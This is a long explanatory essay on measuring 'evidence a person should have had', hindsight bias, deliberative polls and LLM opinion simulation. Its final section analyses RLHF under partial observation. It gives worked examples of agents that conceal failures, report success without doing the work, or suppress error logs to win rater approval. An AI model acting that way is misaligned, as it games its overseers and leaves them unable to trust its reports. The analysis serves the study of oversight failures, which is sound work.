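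Feldman and Conee reply that it depends on what he noticed. If he knows that a respected colleague is objecting, he already has some evidence against his theory, even if he missed the details. If he is so lost in thought that he notices nothing, neither his evidence nor his justification has changed, although we may think less of his character. Likewise, if the physician has seen a headline on the cover of the unread journal about oxygen and eye damage, the headline is part of the physician's evidence.

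Feldman later gave a more everyday example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* retells. A professor remembers from yesterday's paper that a film starts at 8:00. Today's paper is in his hand and lists it at 7:30, but he doesn't look. His wife says he wasn't justified in believing it started at 8:00. Feldman thinks he was, because what to believe now is a separate question from whether to look for more evidence. In *The Ethics of Belief* (2000), he treated the second question as prudential or moral, which depends on a person's options and what they care about.

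Even "the evidence a person has" needs a definition. Feldman's *Having Evidence* (1988) counts only what the person is currently thinking of, as Perrine explains in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (2018). Perrine objects that he knows he lives in China even when he is asleep. Designers who build a dataset of the evidence people have seen will face a version of this problem, because a browser log may include a page that the deliberator read three weeks ago and has forgotten. They can't decide from the log alone whether to count that page.

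### Evidence that lowers the ceiling

Sanford Goldberg takes the physician's neglect more seriously. In *Should have known*, he argues that a person should have known something if they didn't know it but needed to in order to meet other people's legitimate expectations. Many such expectations come with a social role. A baby's parents are entitled to expect a physician, but not the hospital's accountant, to keep up with research on premature babies.

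Goldberg's *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) adds a rule for how much this matters. A belief can be no more justified than the person's own evidence makes it, and no more justified than it would have been if the person had also had the evidence they should have had. Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, tries stating the rule in terms of probabilities. If E is the evidence a person has and N is the evidence they neglected, then

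justified confidence in p ≤ the smaller of Pr(p | E) and Pr(p | E and N).

For the physician, the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, so the ceiling is 0.1. It stays at 0.1 even if the physician had good reason to expect nothing new in the journal, which is why Goldberg calls the doctrine strict liability. If the article had supported the treatment, and reading it would have raised the physician's confidence to 0.97, the ceiling would have been 0.9.

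Designers shouldn't use this ceiling as a findable-evidence label, because the ceiling can never be higher than the verdict on seen evidence, while J(q, E_find) can be higher or lower. Suppose many people are 70% confident in various claims, and the evidence they missed would raise half of them to 90% and lower the other half to 50%. Their average verdict after a proper search is 70%, but the average ceiling is 60%. A predictor trained on the ceilings would wrongly learn that searching makes people more doubtful on average.

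Benton doubts the rule for another reason. If the unread article has already lowered the physician's justification to 0.1, reading the article can't lower it further. Yet one would expect the reading to be what lowers it. Goldberg could answer that neglect and reading each lower justification part of the way, but Benton points out that Goldberg would then need to say how much each contributes.

Some of Benton's other cases concern the word "should". People may tell someone who confidently asserts a falsehood that they should have known better, even if there was no evidence to find. In another case, a professor always returns her reviews within a week, so editors expect the next one just as quickly, but she breaks no rule if it is late. Similarly, if we measure findability by counting how many searchers find the evidence, the count shows what we can expect people to find, but we need a further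 argument to show that they were obliged to find it.

A community's expectations can also be bad. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, a book chapter critical of Goldberg, imagines a society whose members routinely disbelieve people who report sexual assault. If social expectations alone decided which evidence counts, members of that society could ignore the victims' testimony and their beliefs would not be at fault. Hand had the same worry about a trade that was slow to adopt radios. A dataset could have this problem too. If every recruited searcher skips court filings or pages in Spanish, those sources will look unfindable in a count of what the searchers found.

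The chapter also compares two bad detectives. Greg glances around a crime scene, finds nothing, and doesn't conclude that the butler did it. Dave searches thoroughly and finds conclusive evidence, but can't bring himself to believe it because the butler is his friend. Both fail to do what people expect of a detective, but Greg has an information gap and Dave has a reasoning gap. A dataset that records only "wrong verdict" for both would not distinguish these failures. Designers can distinguish them by scoring the search separately from the conclusion, without settling what "justified" means.

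Evidence that a person should have had can be misleading. In a thought experiment from Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973), a woman reads an accurate newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. She doesn't know that the authorities have since issued false denials, which nearly everybody else has seen. Harman thought that the denials stop her from knowing about the assassination, even though she hasn't seen them. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues that the unseen denials either make no difference to her knowledge or remove it by making her belief unjustified. He acknowledges that the second view is a minority one. *Against normative defeat* (2021) rejects it and describes people in such cases as having lucky or undeserved justification.

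The case is simpler for a predictor. If a proper search would have uncovered the denials, J(q, E_find) is lower than J(q, E_seen), although the woman's original belief was true. A findable-evidence label records what she would conclude after the search, even if the evidence she finds is misleading.

### Is there a duty to keep looking?

In *The Epistemic Duty to Seek More Evidence* (1998), Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argue that people who aim to believe truths and avoid falsehoods have a duty to seek more evidence about anything of which they aren't certain. Taken literally, that duty never ends, so a physician who followed it could spend a whole shift checking the evidence on oxygen and never treat the baby. If a dataset were built on this rule, findable evidence would move toward complete information, because any time limit would cut short a search that ought to continue.

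In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" comes from the Greek for "inquire"), Jane Friedman argues that familiar rules about belief conflict with the rules of inquiry. For example, somebody who wants to count the windows of the Chrysler Building has to ignore much of the other evidence on the street, even though the usual rules would allow them to form beliefs from all of it. In *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman also asks whether a person has to use the best strategy for answering a question or may use a less good one. A designer faces much the same question when choosing between ten minutes of search and an hour.

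Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, replies that the two sets of rules can be reconciled. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that rules of inquiry are practical rather than distinctively about belief, which is close to Feldman's position. The dissertation *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* (2023) likewise defends evidentialism against objections about people who fail to gather evidence. The practical view suits a dataset better because how long a person ought to search depends on what is at stake and what else they could do with the time, and can't be determined from facts about the claim itself.

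### A definition a dataset could use

Designers can turn findable evidence into something they can measure. A document is findable if at least a stated share of competent searchers find it within a stated time, by a stated date, using stated tools. Let F(d) be the share who find document d under those conditions, and let s be the share required. Then

E_find = {d : F(d) ≥ s}.

To estimate F(d), researchers recruit people who have passed a short test of search skills, give them the question without the answer, and log what they open and read. The searches have to take place on the date in question or use an archive frozen at that date, because ordinary date filters let later pages through.

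Suppose Priya wants to know whether a second-hand child car seat is safe to buy. The manufacturer has recalled the model because of a faulty buckle, and the notice is on a regulator's website under the model number. The probability that Priya would call the seat safe is 0.85 if she hadn't seen the notice and 0.1 if she had. Researchers ask 100 competent searchers to look into the same seat with an ordinary search engine. The label in the table is the answer Priya would be more likely to give.

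| Time limit | Searchers who find the notice | Label if half must find it | Label if three-quarters must find it | Average probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22% | Safe | Safe | 0.69 |
| 15 minutes | 48% | Safe | Safe | 0.49 |
| 30 minutes | 66% | Unsafe | Safe | 0.36 |
| 60 minutes | 81% | Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.24 |

If the required share is half, raising the time allowed from 15 minutes to 30 changes the label. If the time allowed is 30 minutes, raising the required share from half to three-quarters also changes it. The seat, the notice and Priya are the same in every case. If Priya decided the day before the regulator published the notice, every label is "safe".

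The last column is the average of Priya's answers when she is given each searcher's evidence in turn, as in the audit example in the first section. At 15 minutes this average is just below one half, although the notice doesn't count as findable under either cutoff. The average is the better target for predicting what Priya would say after a search of that length. A cutoff is more useful for telling her, or a court, which documents a proper search should have included.

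The 15-minute label could also change with a different group of searchers. With 100 searchers, the margin of error around 48% is about ten percentage points either way, so more than half of another group could easily have found the notice. Reducing the margin to three points would take more than 1,000 searchers for this one question. Designers who can't recruit that many should publish the measured share along with the label, so that users can see which labels would have changed if a few searchers had got different results.

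Counting documents separately also causes errors. If 30% of searchers find the notice and another 30% find a newspaper article about the recall, 60% know about the recall, but neither page passes the half-share test. Counting everyone who learns of the recall from either page is better. Two pages that matter only together can cause the opposite error. If 60% of searchers find each page, both pass the test, but as few as 20% may have found both. A label based on the pair could then rest on evidence that four out of five searchers never had together. Giving the deliberator one searcher's complete set of pages, and repeating this with other searchers' sets, avoids the problem.

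Recruited searchers have an advantage over Priya because someone has told them to search. The physicist in Kornblith's example missed the objection because he didn't know there was anything to listen for. Researchers can weaken the hint by including many seats that haven't been recalled, so that the question doesn't suggest a problem. They would still be measuring what people find once they start looking, and would need separate data on how many people start.

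### "Could have found" and "should have found"

F(d) measures what people could have found. To get from there to what they should have found, one needs the costs. Hand supplied a formula in another case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability P of the loss it would prevent times the size L of that loss:

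B < P × L.

Say half an hour of Priya's time is worth $15. About 3% of second-hand car seats are under recall, and a half-hour search finds a recall notice 66% of the time if there is one, so P, the chance that her search finds a notice, is 0.03 × 0.66, or about 0.02. If using a recalled seat costs $50,000 on average, counting the small chance of a terrible injury, the search is worth about $990, and Priya should do it. Now suppose she is buying a suitcase and P is the same, but the only danger is a broken handle that costs her $100. The search is then worth about $2, which is less than her time. Both notices are equally easy to find, but only the one about the car seat is evidence she should have had.

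People can also find evidence that they ought to leave alone. A juror with a phone, for example, could look up the dashcam clip of Nadia's crash. It is more controversial to say that people ought to have had evidence they couldn't find. In a note to *Should have known*, Goldberg accepts that a person should sometimes have known a fact that they had no reasonable way of knowing, because others were still right to expect them to know it. The tug captains' case makes this more plausible. They couldn't have heard the forecast that evening, but the coal's owners could reasonably expect whoever ran the tugs to have heard it. It would still be unwise to include such evidence in a dataset's E_find, since no searcher in the captains' position would have found it. Designers can record it separately as a failure of equipment or preparation.

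Better search tools change what both standards require. Suppose an AI assistant reads the model number from a photograph and finds recall notices as often as the half-hour search did, but takes one minute. The car-seat notice now passes the half-share test at five minutes, when only 22% found it before. The burden of the suitcase search also falls from $15 to 50 cents, and the search is worth $2. Priya should therefore search for notices about the suitcase too, even though its risk is the same as before.

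This is roughly what happened with radio. A tug owner couldn't have been at fault for missing a broadcast before there were any, but by 1928 a receiver was cheap enough for Hand to require one, even if most companies didn't supply it. Labels for old verdicts therefore have to assume the tools people had when they acted. If we judged the 2018 volunteers' searches by what a current assistant finds in the same time, we would label careful people negligent.

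### Why documents look easy to find afterwards

It would be much easier to show people the recall notice and ask how many others would have found it. But people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias, so their answers would probably be too high.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff tested whether learning an outcome makes people think it was more probable. Participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group didn't learn the result. Each of the other groups read that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for most of them. On average, the group that didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, and the group that read the British had won gave it 57%. The corresponding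 figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Participants considered whether a city should pay for a drawbridge operator through the winter to guard against a flood. They were told to favour the precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Among people deciding in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. Others had the same background information but acted as jurors after a flood had happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not paying. A third group was also warned about hindsight and told to think about how events could have gone differently. This made no real difference, and 56% of them found the city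 negligent.

Neither experiment asked about documents, and both used hypothetical cases, so they don't show how much people would overrate the recall notice. But the same mechanism applies easily to the suitcase example, where a person who knows there is a recall tends to replace the 3% chance with certainty. The half-hour search then seems to be worth 0.66 × $100 = $66 instead of $2, and Priya seems negligent for skipping it.

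Knowing that a document exists also makes it easier to think of the right search terms. AVeriTeC's annotators had this advantage because they had already read the fact-check. An annotator like this who estimates how easily someone else could have found the document has to imagine not knowing which question to ask. If the drawbridge experiment is a guide, telling annotators to ignore what they know won't help much, so the estimate should come from people who have never seen the document.

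The same caution applies to the captain who testified that he "certainly" would have sheltered if he had heard the forecast, because by then he knew about the gale and the lost barges. The four tugs that sheltered on 8 March are better evidence, because their captains chose before anybody knew how bad the storm would be. A predictor whose own search has turned up the recall notice has the same kind of hindsight as the captain who testified. Its estimate of how many people would have found the notice needs checking against logs from searchers who started without it.

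## Estimating what survey respondents would think if better informed

The car-seat example assumed that Priya would call the seat safe with probability 0.1 after reading the recall notice. Nobody can observe that probability if she never reads the notice. Survey researchers have the same problem on a larger scale, because many voters know little about the policies in polls. Some estimate informed opinion statistically, using respondents who already know more, while others inform people and ask them again.

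### Borrowing opinions from people who know more

The statistical method starts with a survey that includes a quiz. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* gives the example of asking how many senators each state has. The survey also asks for opinions on policy and for traits such as income, sex and party. Let k be a respondent's quiz score, from 0 to 1, and let x be a trait. The researcher fits

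Pr(yes) = F(a + bx + ck + dxk),

where F turns the sum into a probability, and then predicts every respondent's answer with k set to 1. In practice x is a list of traits, each with its own b and d.

The last term lets knowledge move different people in different directions. Bartels thought it implausible that information would make all voters more Republican, or all more Democratic, whatever their circumstances.

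Suppose a city asks residents whether it should charge a toll for driving into the centre. Let x be 1 for people who drive to work and 0 for everyone else. Leaving out F to keep the arithmetic simple, say the fitted equation is

Pr(yes) = 0.40 − 0.05x + 0.30k − 0.45xk.

Half the residents drive to work, and everybody scores 0.6 on the quiz.

| | Support now (k = 0.6) | Imputed support (k = 1) | Change in points |
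|---|---|---|---|
| Non-drivers | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Drivers | 26% | 20% | −6 |
| All residents | 42% | 45% | +3 |

Residents' probabilities change by nine points on average, but support across the city changes by only three, because the drivers' changes partly cancel out the non-drivers'.

*Uninformed Votes* (Bartels 1996) used surveys from six US presidential elections, 1972 to 1992, to compare voters' choices with the choices imputed to them if fully informed. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed from the imputed probability by about ten percentage points. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. These results contradicted both of the ideas Bartels tested, that voters use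 shortcuts to vote as if they were informed and that their errors cancel out across the electorate.

Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, applied the approach to opinions on policy and stressed that knowledge is unevenly spread. He estimated that a better-informed American public would want a smaller role for government on some questions and more liberal social policies on others. Uneven knowledge changes the result in the toll example. If drivers score 0.9 on the quiz and non-drivers 0.3, the average score is still 0.6, but measured support drops to 35%, almost ten points below the informed figure. Support drops because the non-drivers, whose views would change most with more knowledge, now know the least.

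All the imputed numbers are based on what other people said. A non-driver's 70% is the model's estimate for non-drivers with perfect quiz scores, so those people stand in for this non-driver, just as people who found the audit report stood in for those who missed it. People with perfect quiz scores are also far from fully informed.

### Informing people and asking again

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, began developing deliberative polling in the 1980s and later refined it with Robert Luskin. Organisers survey a random sample of people and send them briefing materials that experts have checked for balance. The participants then meet in small moderated groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. The American Interest's *What I Learned from Listening to Americans Deliberate* (2019) says the aim is to find out what the public would conclude if everyone could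 weigh the arguments "under good conditions".

The research organisation NORC selected a nationally representative sample of 523 registered voters for America in One Room, held over a weekend in September 2019. Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues report in *How Polarized is America . . . Really?* that the voters came from 47 states and discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

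Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that participants' policy attitudes changed greatly, bringing the parties closer together, and that hostility between the parties fell greatly. Fishkin told Salon that the control group "didn't change appreciably at all on the issues", so news events or answering the survey twice are unlikely explanations. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, found that participants' voting intentions still differed significantly from the control group's about a year later.

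Some of the changes were small. The survey included five statements about "those people" on the other side. Most were negative, such as the claim that they weren't thinking clearly. Wali and Tayyab (2026) calculate in *Before You Poll with LLMs* that average hostility on these items fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell by 0.37 among Republicans and 0.07 among Democrats.

Unlike imputation, a deliberative poll gives designers an answer from the person whose judgment they want to predict and a record of the briefing that person received. But deliberative polls are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to inform people.

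One way to estimate what respondents would think if better informed is to give them a single fact. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) combined ordinary surveys with randomised experiments about facts such as whether crime was rising and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. Gilens found that many Americans held views they would not have held if they had known the facts. A label from this kind of experiment shows only what people think with one more fact and otherwise the same evidence.

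Another is a conversation with a chatbot. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models, mostly about policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. The policy conversations took ten minutes on average. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such relationship. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls, but was almost unchanged (+0.03) after the policy conversations with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users' existing views more than a room of strangers would, although they didn't test this.

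Researchers can also pay people to inform themselves. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) analyses a scheme for products that consumers don't yet know. Participants bet on the average price the group will say it would pay, then state their own price. Betting well requires knowing what the product is worth to people, so a large enough prize encourages participants to research it. With enough participants, the average answer approaches what it would be if everyone were informed, at least if they settle into a favourable pattern of behaviour. No scheme can offer equally strong guarantees for the number of people who would buy at a given price. This limit matters for prediction datasets, which need individual verdicts as well as averages. The result is purely theoretical and assumes an unlimited budget.

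### Do the two methods agree?

*Knowledge and Collective Preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared imputed opinion with the results of a deliberative poll for the same respondents. Both methods showed that political awareness strongly affects individuals' preferences in several major policy areas, but that these effects partly cancel out when the preferences are aggregated.

That kind of agreement isn't enough for labels. Suppose the city held a deliberative poll on the toll, and support rose by 12 points among drivers and fell by 6 among non-drivers. The average individual change would be nine points and the overall change three, as in the imputation, but the two methods would give different results for every resident. A designer should therefore compare them person by person, or at least group by group.

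One reason they might disagree is that people choose how much to learn about politics. Non-drivers who follow city politics may have liked tolls before they knew anything about them. Suppose knowledge accounts for only 10 points of the 30-point gap between the least and best informed non-drivers, and whatever made them interested accounts for the other 20. A non-driver who scores 0.6 would then move from 58% to 62% after learning the rest, so the imputed label of 70% would be too high.

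Researchers can reduce this error by adding traits to the equation or by matching people who are alike in everything except knowledge. Some researchers who matched American voters this way found that the poorly informed voted much like the well informed, which suggests that part of the effect in earlier work came from other differences. Adding traits can also hide part of the effect of knowledge. For example, if learning about a policy led someone to change party, holding party constant leaves out that part of the effect. Randomly assigning who receives information, as in Gilens's experiments, avoids both problems.

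A second reason is that quizzes test general political knowledge instead of the facts relevant to a particular question. Somebody can name every senator without knowing how tolls affect traffic. Gilens found that measures of general knowledge don't adequately capture the effect of policy-specific facts. General knowledge is still a reasonable proxy for comparing groups, because a person who scores well has probably picked up many of the hundreds of relevant facts that nobody could list or test. But it is weak support for a label on one question.

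Gilens also found that specific facts made the biggest difference to people with the most general knowledge, perhaps because these people were better at using the facts. Setting k to 1 may therefore give the imputed respondent better reasoning as well as more information. A designer who wants to change only the respondents' information should give them the specific facts instead.

### What a briefing adds besides facts

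Hewitt and colleagues, who use deliberative polls as a standard for judging chatbots, concede that when experts choose what goes into a briefing, they can't do so from a "view from nowhere". If a briefing on the toll covered air quality thoroughly but said little about shops in the centre, that choice would affect residents' verdicts.

Organisers try to prevent slanted briefings by consulting people from competing sides and letting participants question the experts. The Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs the American polls, also publishes its briefing materials so critics can check them. Imputation has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the quiz questions, and that choice is less visible. The sensible course for a dataset is to name the target as J(q, E_brief), the person's judgment after this particular briefing, and store the briefing with the label. Designers with the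 budget could write two briefings and give each to half the sample. A large difference between the halves would show that informed opinion on the question depends heavily on which briefing people receive.

Briefings also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration and many other issues out of their test because the relevant information had changed since the polls.

Another objection is that participants' opinions after a deliberative poll can reflect new evidence, different reasoning and social pressure all at once. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large online deliberations, reports that the support expressed in a discussion strongly predicted how participants' opinions changed, especially when speakers justified their views well. A good justification may contain a new fact, but it may also show listeners how to weigh facts they already had. Listeners may also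 go along with the group.

The 2017 South Korean poll on two nuclear reactors comes closer to separating the effects of information and deliberation, because its organisers surveyed the panel between stages. Jang and colleagues report that, among those who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The whole net change therefore occurred during the information stage.

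The discussion may still have affected individuals, since people may have switched in both directions. *Beyond Polarization* found a lot of this movement, in which participants changed places relative to one another instead of shifting together. To separate the effects of the briefing and the discussion properly, researchers would need one group that only reads the briefing and another that also discusses it.

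People often talk to others before they make up their minds, so a judgment reached after discussion still counts as considered. But a designer who wants to estimate J(q, E), where only the evidence changes, should use the group that read the evidence without discussing it.

### Language models that simulate the second survey

If a model could predict what people would say after a briefing, designers could produce informed labels without convening anyone. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested such predictions against real participants, and so far the predictions have been poor.

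Wali and Tayyab gave five models the personal details of America in One Room participants, such as age, party and education. The models answered the survey questions as those people, once without the briefing materials and once with them. The table shows how hostility toward the other party changed. The last column compares each result with the real change of −0.21. It also includes a simple forecast that nobody changes.

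| | Change in hostility | Distance from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of no change | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

No model predicted more accurately than a forecast that assumed no change. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile to the other party after reading balanced material, while three other models overstated the improvement among real voters by a factor of five to seven. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, where it got the direction of change wrong on 12 of 47, compared with four of the five questions about the other party.

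The comparison isn't quite fair, as Wali and Tayyab acknowledge, because the real participants also spent a weekend in discussion. The models' result on another test is harder to excuse. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about the history of pasta, gardening and chess, hostility among the simulated voters fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change among real people after the actual event. Designers should run a placebo test like this on any model they want to use to estimate J(q, E).

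Newer models did no better on the Korean poll. Jang and colleagues used six, including versions of GPT-6, with extended reasoning switched off. At the start, 29% to 89% of each simulated panel favoured resuming construction. Reading summaries of both sides lowered support in five of the six panels, whereas support rose in the real panel. After three rounds of debate, all six had a majority for halting, with 31% to 49% in favour of resuming. These final figures were at least 10 points too low, while predicting no change from the opening survey would have been off by about two points.

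When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. Evidently, a model can state the result of a deliberation and still fail to reproduce it when simulating the participants. Hiding the plant's real name made little difference.

Predictions are better when the model is given each person's starting opinion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after reading three Reddit comments on each of three topics, such as universal basic income. Six models received the same comments and a profile of each person. When the profile included the person's real opening answer, five of the six showed no significant bias toward agreeing or disagreeing. Their predictions were off by between 0.64 and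 0.82 points on average. When the models had to infer the opening answer from demographic and personality details, all six failed. Leaving out those details made no consistent difference when the real opening answer was included.

Even with that help, the simulated people changed their minds too often and by too little, while many real participants didn't change theirs at all. The models' rankings of how convincing people would find each comment also had almost no correlation with the participants' own rankings.

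*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) reports a similar problem with single arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts, and had eight models judge each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People responded better to replies that added new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since a reply can fail because the poster never read it.

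Simulated groups also tend to agree too much. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded 697 four-person discussions among Americans, along with each person's private opinion before and after on a six-point scale. The standard deviation of opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. After the researchers trained the model on messages and opinions from other groups, it fell by only 0.06. Training also brought the model closer to people on topics it hadn't seen, although the model still made errors about how individuals changed.

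That is the most encouraging result so far, and it depended on data from real people who took part in discussions. Designers of a model that predicts informed verdicts would need similar records of each person's first answer, the exact text they read, and their answer afterwards. They should score the predicted change separately from the predicted final answer. Most people in Pohl and colleagues' study ended close to their first answer, so a model can get the final answer nearly right by copying the first, without learning anything about how people respond to evidence.

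## Feedback from raters who see part of what an AI system did

If a model that predicts survey answers assumes the wrong evidence, its forecasts are inaccurate, but the respondents' opinions don't change. The error matters more when developers train a second AI system to produce whatever the predictor scores highly, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. Raters pick the output they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system under training learns to produce outputs that the reward model predicts raters will prefer.

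A reward model trained on raters' labels learns to predict their verdict on the evidence they saw, which is often only part of what happened. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a software agent may run a long series of commands and then write a one-paragraph summary. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Watching the video twice might not have helped them, because a flat image gives little sense of depth.

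### What the rater sees and what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. Let s be everything that happened during a task, and let G(s) be the true return, which is how good s is by the rater's own values. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about what may have produced it. The rater's approval follows the apparent return, the expected value of G under that belief:

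G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over every course of events s′ that the rater considers possible. When comparing two outputs, the rater picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in G_obs)),

where β measures how reliably the rater picks the one that looks better. If raters saw everything, enough of these comparisons would determine G up to a constant, which makes no difference to which behaviour is best. With a partial view, standard RLHF learns G_obs instead.

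Suppose an agent runs a job and writes a report. Success is worth 10 and failure −10. A rater who sees a clean report believes that the job succeeded with probability 0.9, so every clean report looks worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

The rater overrates a concealed failure by 18 and underrates a genuine success by 2. The rater correctly gives −10 to a failure that the agent admits. The table uses a 60% chance that the agent succeeds if it does the work.

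| What the agent does | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work and admits failures | 2 | 0.8 |
| Does the work and conceals failures | 2 | 8 |
| Skips the work and always reports success | −10 | 8 |

Training the agent for approval favours concealment, and once the agent conceals every failure, it gets no extra reward for doing the work. The reward model's error does not reveal this, because a model that predicts 8 for every clean report matches the rater's scores exactly. The Clairvoyant baseline, by contrast, had access to the truth but mispredicted the volunteers.

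The rater's belief could have been accurate at first. If the agent originally failed to report one in six of its failures, 90% of its clean reports were genuine. After training, only 60% are genuine, but the rater still believes 90%. Lang and colleagues show that average approval would equal the average true return if raters knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. In the example, such raters would give the concealing agent's clean reports a 2. The researchers call this case unrealistic, partly because the system's behaviour keeps changing during training.

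### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The gap between apparent and true return can go either way, so Lang and colleagues define two errors:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

They average each error over everything a policy does, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Then they compare the policy RLHF produces with the truly best one.

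A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the truly best policy and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but is truly worse. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning what to do next. Spending the whole hour on past work would inform the adviser better but waste the meeting.

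Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best with one that looks best but isn't truly best. The best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Write V for a policy's average true return and V_obs for its average apparent return. Then

V_obs = V + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises V_obs and lowers V, so the overestimation error minus the underestimation error must grow. Either the overestimation error rises, which is deceptive inflation because V_obs also rises, or the underestimation error falls, which is overjustification because V also falls.

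The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect training, and raters who choose by expected value with some random noise. Real raters fit this description less well, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are, and they could be tiny. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

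The definitions also fit some cases awkwardly. The agent that skips the work shows deceptive inflation, since its average overestimation error is 18 and the honest agent's is 0. But it also counts as overjustifying, although it explains nothing, because its underestimation error is lower than the honest agent's (0 against 1.2) and its true return is worse. One policy in the paper's own experiments also gets both labels.

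### An agent that can hide its error messages

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package for Nvidia chips. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hid the failure. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for two of its test cases. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure when CUDA doesn't appear in the log.

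| After installing the driver, the agent | True return (50% chance of success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% chance of success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the agent should try it and log any errors, but hiding the errors looks better to the rater. If the chance is 10%, the agent should stop without trying, but the suspicious rater sees no errors in the log and assumes the agent hid them. RLHF then favours attempting the installation, even though it will probably fail, because the rater can see the failure.

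Making raters more suspicious is therefore an unreliable fix. Raters prefer a silent log to a visible failure unless they think a silent log hides a failure more than five-sixths of the time, so a rater who puts the figure at 80% still rewards hiding. And if the chance of success is below one-third, RLHF won't lead to the right policy, which is to stop, however suspicious the raters are. Trying CUDA and hiding the errors produces either a visible success or the same silent log as stopping, so it always looks better to raters than stopping.

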